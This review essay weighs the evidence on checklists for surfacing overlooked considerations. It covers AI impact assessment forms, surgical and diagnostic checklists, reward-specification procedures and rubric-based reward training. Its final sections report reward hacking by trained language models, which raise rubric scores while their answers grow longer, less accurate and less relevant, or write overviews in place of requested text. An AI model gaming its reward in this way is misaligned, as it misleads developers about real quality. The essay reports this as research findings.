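Some organisations require staff to complete a form about an AI system's possible effects. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tried three such forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government and an American council of government information officers. The 38 participants were students in a course on AI and society. Teams of three or four played the roles of scientist, product manager and user representative at a company with a realistic video chatbot. Half the teams considered a general-purpose version of the chatbot, and the other half considered one that interviewed job applicants.

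Students chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety, before and after the exercise, and half changed their answer. Their average concern about this kind of AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no comparison group, and a lively discussion without any form might have had the same effect.

Discussion alone is less likely to explain the differences between forms, because some of the students' new concerns matched the wording of the form they had used. Each student also named three issues that the company should address. After the exercise, five students who had used Microsoft's form named stereotyping, and nobody else did. Several who had used the American form were worried about children, and only that form had a question about them.

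Since everyone could name only three issues, anyone who added stereotyping had to drop something else. The study therefore shows that forms can redirect students' attention, but not that students considered more issues overall. A form might also direct attention away from issues it leaves out. One student who used the Canadian form complained that it had no question about accessibility or about which groups the chatbot might harm most.

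Students also found the forms hard to apply to the general-purpose chatbot, whose harms would depend on how customers used it. A team that trains a language model for many uses has the same difficulty when deciding what to reward.

### When everyone has to answer

Most of these trials used volunteers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that people who volunteer to evaluate tools for responsible AI ("RAI") are likely to care about the subject already, and that earlier studies did not control for this. Some evidence suggests that other developers think less about harm. Before building Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered possible harms, and none of the other six did.

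A compulsory checklist also reaches uninterested researchers. NeurIPS, one of the conferences in the audit by Birhane and colleagues, began requiring authors to describe the possible negative effects of their research. The audited papers all predate this rule and almost none mentioned such effects, so the rule almost certainly made authors write about harm more often. But according to Wang and colleagues, studies of the statements found that they tended to cover the same few topics, such as privacy and bias, and often lacked details or ways to reduce the harm.

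NeurIPS later replaced the statements with a paper checklist, a fixed set of questions that authors answer about their work. The closest evidence on how authors treat such questions comes from another field, language processing. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined a similar checklist from the EMNLP 2025 conference. Authors often treated the question about risks as optional, answered it vaguely or very briefly, or simply denied that their work had any risks. They complied least with a question about the ethics of their data.

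A short answer is not always evasive, because some papers carry little risk. Still, the pattern suggests that requiring an answer is a more reliable way to get a response than to make people think about the question. The paper recommends that reviewers look harder at the checklist when the main text does not discuss risks, which would at least make a careless answer harder to get away with.

Checklists for papers also come late, usually after authors have chosen the training objective and trained the model. Readers may learn of an omission from an honest answer, but the authors will rarely start again because of it.

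### What the studies measured

The table shows how close each study came to measuring an improvement in a system. It includes the fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues, although they did not test its effects.

| Study | More considerations | Better considerations | Changed objective | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Whether and when engineers raised an issue | Not measured | Spoken plans only | Not measured |
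| Buçinca and colleagues | Kinds of harm from the crowd and GPT-3 | Opinions of nine specialists | Not measured | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of harms listed | Ratings of likelihood and severity | Not measured | Not measured |
| Johnson and Heidari | Not measured | Students' own priorities | Not measured | Not measured |
| Madaio and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
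| *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* | Not measured | Quality of authors' answers | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these studies had people choose a loss function, metric or label with and without a checklist. Guerdan and colleagues came closer by giving data scientists an imaginary project with several outcomes that a model could predict. They asked each person how they would proceed, then showed them plots of how well models predicted each outcome. The exercise involved no checklist, but researchers could turn it into a trial by giving half the participants a list of questions before they chose.

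Tools can also change an objective without revealing an omitted consideration. *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (Kommiya Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed, 2024) cites research by Deng and colleagues in which practitioners reformulated their problem to suit the formats that fairness toolkits supported. For instance, a hospital team that wanted to predict how ill patients would become might settle for a yes-or-no label because its toolkit accepted nothing else. A trial that only counted changed objectives would record this as a success, so researchers would also need to judge whether the new objective was better.

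Project records may not help much with that judgement. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 technical practitioners and found that they did not systematically document how they turned broad values into technical choices. Researchers would probably have to save each version of the objective as the team wrote it.

### Box-ticking, ownership and authority

Critics object that a checklist can replace the thinking it should encourage. A team may complete the form, take this as proof that the system is acceptable and stop looking for problems. Responsibility may then shift from the people who choose the objective to the form, or to whoever signed it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training programme built partly around a checklist, cites Madaio and colleagues on this danger and has participants debate the questions in groups. It presents the checklist as a reminder of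 issues to consider, some of which may not apply.

The answers from EMNLP support the first part of the objection. Specialists who tried AHA! also worried that teams would paste its suggestions into an assessment or tick boxes and "call it a day", so Buçinca and colleagues advise teams to think for themselves before consulting it. A team could answer the Canadian form truthfully and do very little. A student in the classroom study noticed that the form gave credit for having a procedure to handle a problem, but let the organisation design that procedure with no minimum standard.

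The evidence on responsibility weakly suggests the opposite. Johnson and Heidari's students rated how much responsibility machine-learning experts bear, compared with other people, for problems the students had identified. The average rating rose from 4.24 to 4.50 out of 5 after they completed a form, and 15 of the 20 students who changed their rating raised it. But they were playing roles in a class and had no product to defend. An engineer with a deadline might be much more willing to shift responsibility to the form.

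Defenders of checklists reply that the result depends less on the questions than on how an organization uses them. They say someone must be responsible for the answers, the team must get the questions while it can still act on them, and someone must have the authority to stop a launch. The practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues made a similar point about their fairness checklist.

Lack of ownership was a recurring problem in these studies. Johnson and Heidari observe that many impact assessments do not specify who should take part. One participant in the Farsight study said that developers have few incentives to think about harm, and another had never thought about it before. One of Boyd's engineers said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." Boyd proposes making the search for ethical problems part of engineers' job descriptions and rewarding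 it in their reviews. That might encourage engineers to raise considerations they notice but keep to themselves, though the study did not test it.

Timing the questions well is harder than the reply suggests. Early in a project, the team can still change the label or collect other data, but it may know too little to answer. Johnson and Heidari's students had only a one-paragraph description of their chatbot, and many said this was too little to complete the form. Asking once at the start and again when the team has a draft objective would avoid part of the problem but add paperwork.

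Authority to require changes matters most once somebody has identified a problem. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that impact assessments need a forum that can compel developers to change a system, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The public cases fit this argument, since Facebook's staff and some of OpenAI's testers raised concerns that the companies did not act on in time. Farsight had no such mechanism and did not suggest remedies during the study. Some participants came away anxious about harms they felt unable to prevent, and one warned that such a tool might use up people's limited "empathy quota".

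The Canadian form does attach consequences to its answers, converting them into a score that determines which safeguards an agency must adopt. This gives the people filling in the form a reason to aim for a low score. One student wanted to be able to review a finished draft and see which other choices would have lowered the score. That could lead a team to design a safer system, or just to describe the same system more favourably, and someone outside the team would have to check the answers to tell which had happened.

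None of these studies varied who was responsible for the answers, when the questions were asked or who could block a release, so the reply is plausible but they did not test it. The evidence for the box-ticking objection comes mostly from published papers, whose authors had few decisions left to make.

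## Outcome trials of checklists in medicine

The trials with machine-learning teams counted the harms people listed or the concerns they raised, but did not measure how using a checklist affected the people subject to a system. Medical researchers have measured effects on patients, counting deaths and complications in more than 200,000 operations before and after hospitals adopted a checklist. Others have tested checklists for diagnosis, which is more like choosing a training objective than surgery is. These lists remind doctors of diagnoses they may have missed.

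### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items confirm a routine step, such as identifying the patient, giving antibiotics within the past hour or counting the sponges.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

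The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so something else that changed at the same time may have contributed to the improvement. Staff also knew about the study, and people often work more carefully when they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The presence of a data collector in the operating room did not explain the improvement, but teams without one still filled in the study's forms, so they too knew that someone would look at their results.

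The researchers tracked six of the steps, and two of the hospitals show how hard it is to say why patients did better:

| | All six steps done | Antibiotics given correctly | Wound infections | Any complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 98.1% → 96.9% | 4.0% → 2.0% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| Site 5 | 0% → 0% | 29.8% → 96.2% | 20.5% → 3.6% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| All eight | 34.2% → 56.7% | 56.1% → 82.6% | 6.2% → 3.4% | 11.0% → 7.0% |

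Staff at site 5 had often failed to give antibiotics at the right time. When they began to do so, infections fell, as expected. The figure for all six steps stayed at zero because they did not carry out the airway check. Staff at site 1 were already doing nearly everything the researchers tracked, yet complications there fell by about two-fifths. The cause may have been the team briefings, which none of the eight hospitals had routinely held before, or the extra attention that came with the study. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how faithfully teams held the briefings, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

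### The same idea in 101 hospitals

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
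|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009.

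One explanation is that Ontario's surgeons often did not use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted these self-reported figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there fell by 77% for patients whose list was complete, but not for the others. Much of that difference probably arises because a team can more easily complete the list for a stable patient than for one who is bleeding to death.

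Training may also matter. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used much longer lists. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or special intervention.

Ontario's patients also had less to gain. About 61% of them had outpatient surgery, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not a reliable change either.

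Finally, the 2009 study may have overstated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues point to the Hawthorne effect and to hospitals' tendency to publish their successes. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist and three had significantly more, so a report from any one of them could have been misleading. But the Ontario study, like the 2009 one, was a before-and-after comparison, and it relied on administrative records, which are reliable for deaths but not for complications.

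*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two later randomised trials. In one, researchers at an Indian hospital randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications were less common with the checklist, but the total complication rate was not lower. The same surgeons may have treated both groups and carried habits learned from the checklist into operations without it.

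The larger trial covered 4,475 operations in two Norwegian hospitals, which introduced the checklist one surgical specialty at a time, in random order. Total complications fell significantly. However, the researchers excluded the 25.6% of operations in which teams should have used the checklist but did not comply. If those were the hardest or most hurried operations, leaving them out would make the checklist look better than it was.

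*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) includes a Scottish national study in which deaths fell by 36.6%, but Scotland had introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme. Together, the studies suggest that surgical checklists probably prevent some harm, but that an ordinary hospital should not expect the results reported in 2009.

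### Lists of possible diagnoses

A surgeon who forgets to give antibiotics already knows that patients need them, but a doctor who misses a diagnosis may never have thought of it. Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed extending checklists to this problem in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, divides diagnostic checklists into two kinds. Content lists supply medical knowledge, for example by naming diseases that could explain a symptom, and so resemble a master list of objectives. Process lists only prompt doctors to think again, with questions such as "what else can it be?"

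A master list of objectives will usually be incomplete, so the most relevant experiment is one that tested incomplete lists. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 90 medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students had no help, some had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, and others did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for three of the patients and omitted it for the other three. The researchers told these students that the list might not contain the right diagnosis.

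| Help | Correct diagnosis | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write and rank | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The fall from 49% to 43% could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because students with an incomplete list were about nine points more confident than students without help but no more accurate. A team that has worked through a master list of objectives might likewise become more confident in a reward function that still omits something important.

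The incomplete list does not seem to have stopped students from thinking of the missing diagnosis. They included it in their written diagnoses for 66% of patients, compared with 69% when they had only the instruction. In both groups, students often thought of the right diagnosis and then chose another.

If these averages held elsewhere, doctors would do better with a list than without one as long as it contained the right diagnosis for more than about one patient in five. But a real list would probably omit the rare diagnoses, which doctors are also least likely to remember, so it would fail in the cases where they most need help.

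General prompts have done poorly. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested "SLOW", a set of questions that asks doctors what is missing from the data and what else the illness could be. The questions had no effect on accuracy. In the decision experiments, simply asking people to review a list also had almost no effect. These medical trials did not test the kind of warning that worked better in those experiments.

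Results with real patients are also modest. *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors* (Ely and Graber, 2015) found no significant reduction in errors in emergency and urgent care, though the trial was a small pilot. In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, clinicians received 135 reminders to stop and reconsider a diagnosis. They responded to 82, and 13% of the reminders led them to do something new.

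Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, reviewed research up to February 2022 and found that checklists improved diagnostic accuracy in only two of six randomised trials. A broader meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), found a small average gain of 0.2 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, a typical doctor using such a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one.

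### More diseases found, more healthy hearts misread

Nickerson and colleagues measured both missed diagnoses and false alarms in *A checklist manifesto* (2019). They asked 100 trainee emergency doctors to read ten electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients who had fainted. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received a list of seven conditions that can cause fainting.

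| ECG | Correct with the list | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Brugada syndrome | 96% | 78% |
| Long QT syndrome | 86% | 68% |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 26% | 6% |
| Heart block | 99% | 85% |
| Normal | 35% | 72% |

Doctors with the list recognised more of these dangerous conditions but wrongly found disease in 65% of the normal recordings, compared with 28% without it. These effects nearly cancelled out, and average scores were 7.2 out of 10 with the list and 6.8 without it. Only two of the ten recordings were normal, whereas heart problems cause about 15% of fainting cases, so doctors in practice would have many more healthy hearts to misread. The list could still be worth using, however, because missing a fatal condition is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

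The list did not include "normal", and Nickerson and colleagues suspect that some doctors treated the test as multiple choice. A list of measurements to check may carry less risk of this. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) had 17 paediatricians read ECGs using a form with ten specific findings to check, such as whether one interval exceeded a stated length, while 14 others read the same ECGs without it. The form neither increased false alarms nor improved detection. Paediatricians with the form identified 72.5% of the recordings that indicated a risk of sudden death, compared with 79.2% for those without it. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough when the reader lacks the expertise to apply it.

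For a training objective, a false alarm would be adding a term for something that hardly matters. A trial could count false alarms by including some objectives that need no changes, as these tests included healthy hearts.

### Confirming known steps and finding new considerations

According to Al-Khafaji and colleagues, sceptics of diagnostic checklists argue that surgical checklists prevent errors of execution, in which people know what to do but fail to do it. The sceptics say that many diagnostic errors are errors of planning, in which people settle on the wrong idea, and that a fixed list may not contain the knowledge they need.

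Their own count gives this some support. Checklists that told doctors to perform particular tasks, such as measuring intervals on an ECG, reduced errors in five of seven studies, while those aimed at doctors' thinking did so in four of ten. The evidence is limited because some checklists fell into both groups and one researcher, Sibbald, led four of the five studies in which task lists reduced errors.

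Choosing a training objective resembles surgery even less than diagnosis does. Every operation needs a sponge count, and anyone in the room can see whether it was done. A doctor making a diagnosis chooses among diseases that textbooks already describe, and a later test may show whether the diagnosis was right. Someone designing a reward function for a new system must find the considerations specific to that system. Several usually matter at once, nobody has a complete list, and no laboratory test will confirm that the designer found them all. The fall in surgical deaths is therefore poor evidence that a checklist would help a designer notice a missing consideration, such as the safety of pedestrians.

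The surgical checklist includes some open questions. Before the first cut, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist raises any concerns specific to the patient. These items resemble category prompts. They may have been what helped at site 1, but they belong to the part of the programme that Haynes and colleagues could not measure.

The surgical evidence applies best to steps in designing a training objective that resemble a sponge count, where people already know that the step is useful and can see whether someone has done it. For example, a team can confirm that it has written down the discount factor, compared the score of a crash with that of a parked car, and matched every term in the reward to the final evaluation.

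For both surgical and machine-learning checklists, it matters whether the steps recorded as complete were actually carried out. Even with researchers following the results, surgical teams in the eight hospitals carried out all six tracked steps for only 56.7% of patients. A developer can tick "considered effects on bystanders" without thinking about them, and there is no physical evidence, such as a missing sponge, to reveal the omission. Completion rates reported by development teams could therefore be as uninformative as Ontario's.

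The surgical programme also changed how hospitals worked. Three of them began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. After that, staff had less need to remember the antibiotics. Similarly, a machine-learning team that keeps leaving out a consideration could build a measurement of it into the standard simulator, so that every new project starts with the data.

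Urbach and colleagues could study a whole province with little effort because hospitals adopted the checklist on different dates and already recorded every death. A large company could also introduce a checklist to its teams at different times, but it lacks an outcome as clear as death within 30 days that every team would record in the same way, with or without the checklist.

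## Tests of objectives written from explicit lists of aims or criteria

Developers of machine-learning systems can turn a checklist into the training objective, either by writing a term for each aim or by having a language model score the system's output against each criterion. Unlike a surgical team, they then don't have to remember to act on the list during training, but the objective still omits anything that isn't on the list.

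### From a list of aims to a formula

Shi and Knox designed a procedure of this kind for people with no training in reinforcement learning. It draws on value-focused thinking, the approach behind the Seagate interviews, and amounts to five steps:

1. List every aim of the task.
2. Ask why each aim matters, and keep asking until the answers are things people want for their own sake. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time".
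3. Choose at least one measurable outcome for each of these.
4. Select the cheapest set of outcomes that covers the rest through cause and effect.
5. Fit the weights by asking someone to compare pairs of imagined trips.

For the route-planning car, their example reaches four outcomes by the third step. Suppose the company estimates what each would cost to measure, and draws a diagram in which long trips and sharp jolts both make passengers less satisfied:

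| Outcome | Cost to measure | Causes in the diagram | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip duration | 1 | None | Yes |
| Money spent | 2 | None | Yes |
| Sharpest jolt, as a sign of a collision | 3 | None | Yes |
| Passenger satisfaction, from a survey | 10 | Duration and jolts | No |

An outcome counts as covered if the company selects it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. Duration and jolts therefore cover satisfaction, so the company can drop the survey and pay 6 instead of 16. In a larger diagram, the company needs the cheapest set of outcomes that blocks every path from a first cause to an outcome that needs covering. Shi and Knox prove that a standard network-flow algorithm finds this set efficiently.

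The rule is safe only if the diagram includes every important cause. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, but they keep only the arrow from time to collisions because the method does not allow loops. If the company added that arrow and drew no other cause of collisions, duration would cover jolts, and the two together would cover satisfaction. The set with the lowest cost, 3, would then be duration and money, the same minutes and dollars used in the reward function that sent the car past the school. To avoid this, the company would have to add other causes of collisions to the diagram, such as following the car in front too closely.

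The last step sets the weights by asking "would you rather" questions. Suppose a passenger values a dollar at between 0 and 10 minutes. She would pay a dollar to save 5 minutes or 2.5 minutes, but not to save 1.25. Her three answers narrow the range to between 1.25 and 2.5 minutes, an eighth of its original width. With more terms, each answer also removes about half of the remaining combinations of weights, so the number of questions stays manageable.

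Each question concerns something earlier answers left open, so the answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox consider this an advantage, but it can also hide mistakes. If the passenger misjudges the first question, the range excludes her true value, and no later answer will reveal the error.

If nobody raises an aim in the first two steps, the later steps don't recover it. Had someone written "avoid streets with schools", asking why might have brought up pedestrians, but asking why about "avoid traffic" brings up only time. The diagram therefore contains no pedestrians, and the imagined trips differ only in minutes, dollars and jolts. A resident who cares about pedestrians would have to compare trips without knowing how many people each one disturbed, which recordings of real trips might have shown her. Even the survey might have pointed to the omission, since some passengers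 dislike passing close to children, but the company dropped it to save money.

Shi and Knox report no experiments, either with people or in simulation, so it is unknown whether non-experts would write a fuller list with this procedure than without it.

### Aims drawn out by two language models

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, automated a similar sequence and tested it in simulators. In EARS, their method, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator who draws out the stakeholder's aims. Following a fixed series of prompts, the models list the objectives people may have, discard any that cannot be measured from the simulator's data, however important, and write a short program to compute each of the rest.

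EARS then generates pairs of outcomes with random values for each measure. For a pandemic, one outcome might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two measures, which should make them easier to compare. A person or a language model picks the better one, and EARS fits weights to the choices.

The researchers used three simulators from Pan and colleagues, covering pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, with two target reward functions for each. They scored each learned function by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the target's. They measured this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. For comparison, they asked Gemini 3, the model they used throughout, to write reward functions directly.

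Telling Gemini more about the goal often did not help it write a better function. In one condition, it received only a description of the task and the available data. In another, it also received a detailed account of the goal, written by a model that had read the target function's code. For the insulin target that puts health first, the score was 0.16 without the account and 0.21 with it. The account did help for the traffic target that consists only of the vehicles' average speed, a single term that is easy to put into words and turn back into a formula. The score for that target rose from 0.67 to 1.00.

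EARS usually did better with the same detailed account. In these tests a language model also made the comparisons:

| Target | Gemini writes the function | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: illness, restrictions and stability | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: mainly health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: mainly financial cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
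| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The sixth target is the pandemic function plus political cost, which one of Pan and colleagues' faulty rewards left out. EARS scored only 0.32 on it, and direct writing did worse. The account stated the political penalty explicitly, so the low scores came from difficulty in turning a known concern into measures and weights. When the target function itself determined the choices, EARS reached 0.73. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same 500 runs to derive those choices and to test the result.

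A short list of aims also worked better than a full inventory of what the simulator could measure. When the researchers skipped the conversation and built imagined outcomes from the raw data, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. They explain that the raw data contains many irrelevant variables, and that most of the questions were about those.

No people took part in these tests. The main tests used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons for each target function, far more than most people would be willing to answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it remains an open question whether people can reason about imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. Each result is an average of only three runs. The tests could not reveal a consideration that the target functions lacked, because those functions defined what mattered.

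Comparing an objective with a reference function is a limited test, even when a system is trained on the objective. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 walking and crawling policies that simulated humanoid robots learned from rewards written by language models. Nine policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged the movement unnatural in all nine.

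### Language models' lists compared with experts'

A more direct test of a model's list is to compare it with a good one. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert chose six published studies in which decision analysts had carefully worked out objectives for an organisation or a policy. They asked GPT-4o mini for objectives in each setting twice, first with a one-sentence request and then with a page of guidance on what makes a good set. They rated the 12 lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and authors from the original studies reviewed the ratings.

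The individual objectives were mostly sound, and the lists had median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists did badly as sets, scoring 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. Most lists contained 20 objectives, many of which were only means to other objectives on the same list.

The lists for automated driving left out speed and comfort but included minimising response time, which matters mainly because it affects safety. A reward function with a term for each item would count safety several times and ignore how long the trip takes. The lists for evacuating large buildings omitted the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the original study on evacuation, said that "Both lists are better than most individuals could create", but advised against using either in a formal analysis.

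The page of guidance made little difference. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six. The model largely failed to follow the instruction to leave out means objectives. For two settings, Simon and Siebert also suggested ways to think of objectives and had an expert criticise the first attempt. Together, these mainly cut each list to six objectives and made it much less redundant. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug development.

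These scores depend on the experts' lists. A valid concern that the experts had overlooked could not raise a list's completeness score and might have counted as inessential. GPT-4o mini is also a small model, much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may omit less. Simon and Siebert found broadly similar results with three larger models of the time, except that Gemini wrote shorter lists.

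### When the list becomes the reward

In these studies, someone still had to turn the objectives into a formula. With a rubric reward, developers use the written criteria directly. They attach a list of weighted criteria to each request, and a second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

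Developers mostly use rubrics where no program can check the answer, as in medical advice. Rubrics can also cover what a program's check leaves out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer does not measure.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested checklist-based training on 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a larger model then listed the ways a response could fail as weighted yes-or-no questions. The larger model used this list to grade pairs of new responses, and short programs helped check requirements such as including a certain word. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to prefer the higher-scoring response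 in each pair.

That model improved on all five benchmarks, which no other source of feedback achieved. On one of them, the share of instructions in which it met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. The paper's title is a little strong, because one of the reward models tested (models that learn to score responses as people would) did better than checklists on two benchmarks of general conversation. However, that reward model made the trained model worse at following detailed constraints.

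In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking. Because they had seen the failure, they were able to add to every list a requirement that the response address the request directly, without needless information and in a suitable tone.

Checklists had a larger gap on safety. When scoring methods had to pick the better of two responses, checklists were right on 71.4% of the safety questions, compared with 93.0% and 90.5% for two reward models. A checklist drawn from a request covers what the user asked for, so if the user asks for dangerous instructions, it can leave out the need to refuse. The researchers say their method is not meant to replace safety training.

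Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and science questions, using a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. They also tried a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, which did worse. They explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and how answers to it commonly fail.

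They then compared who wrote the rubrics, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

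The result was 32.0% with the weakest rubric, hardly higher than the 31.7% with a rating based on a reference answer, though Gunjal and colleagues describe even that rubric as significantly better. The language model's rubrics were as useful as the doctors' only when the model had a good answer to work from.

HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so a model could do well in training and on the test while getting worse in ways that neither set of criteria covers. This problem does not apply to the multiple-choice science test the researchers also used. On that test, training with rubrics improved scores by up to 7% relative to training with the judge's overall rating.

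### What a rubric leaves out

Three of the same researchers later helped test for this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways a rubric score can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may lack a criterion that matters.

Judges made many errors. GPT-4o mini, the judge in the earlier study, credited a medical model with satisfying criteria it had not satisfied before. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. With a better judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

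The better judge could not make up for what the rubrics lacked. The three stronger models compared the trained medical model's answers with the original's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
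| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics explains this. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim, or that require the answer to avoid something, carried 8.6%. Suppose a rubric gives three points for each of three facts and one point for saying nothing false. A short, accurate answer with one fact scores 4 out of 10, while a long answer with all three facts and a dangerous error scores 9.

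A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way the answer could be misleading, bloated or overconfident. The doctors who wrote HealthBench's rubrics gave 76.1% of the weight to things an answer should contain. Experts writing a checklist for a reward function might similarly find it easier to list what the system should achieve than what it should leave alone.

The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers did not retrain with added penalties to see whether quality recovered. They also trained only once in each setting and relied on language models to judge overall quality.

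Several later papers propose repairs. In a weighted sum, a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups some criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing. Neither method can add a criterion missing from the original rubric. *Rubric Dropout* also measures reward hacking by comparing how a weaker and a stronger judge mark the same criteria, which would not reveal a missing criterion.

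Other methods change the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, much as the checklist researchers did by hand. But it keeps to the original rubric's intended requirements, so it may be better at clarifying a known aim than at adding a forgotten one.

### New ideas or familiar ones?

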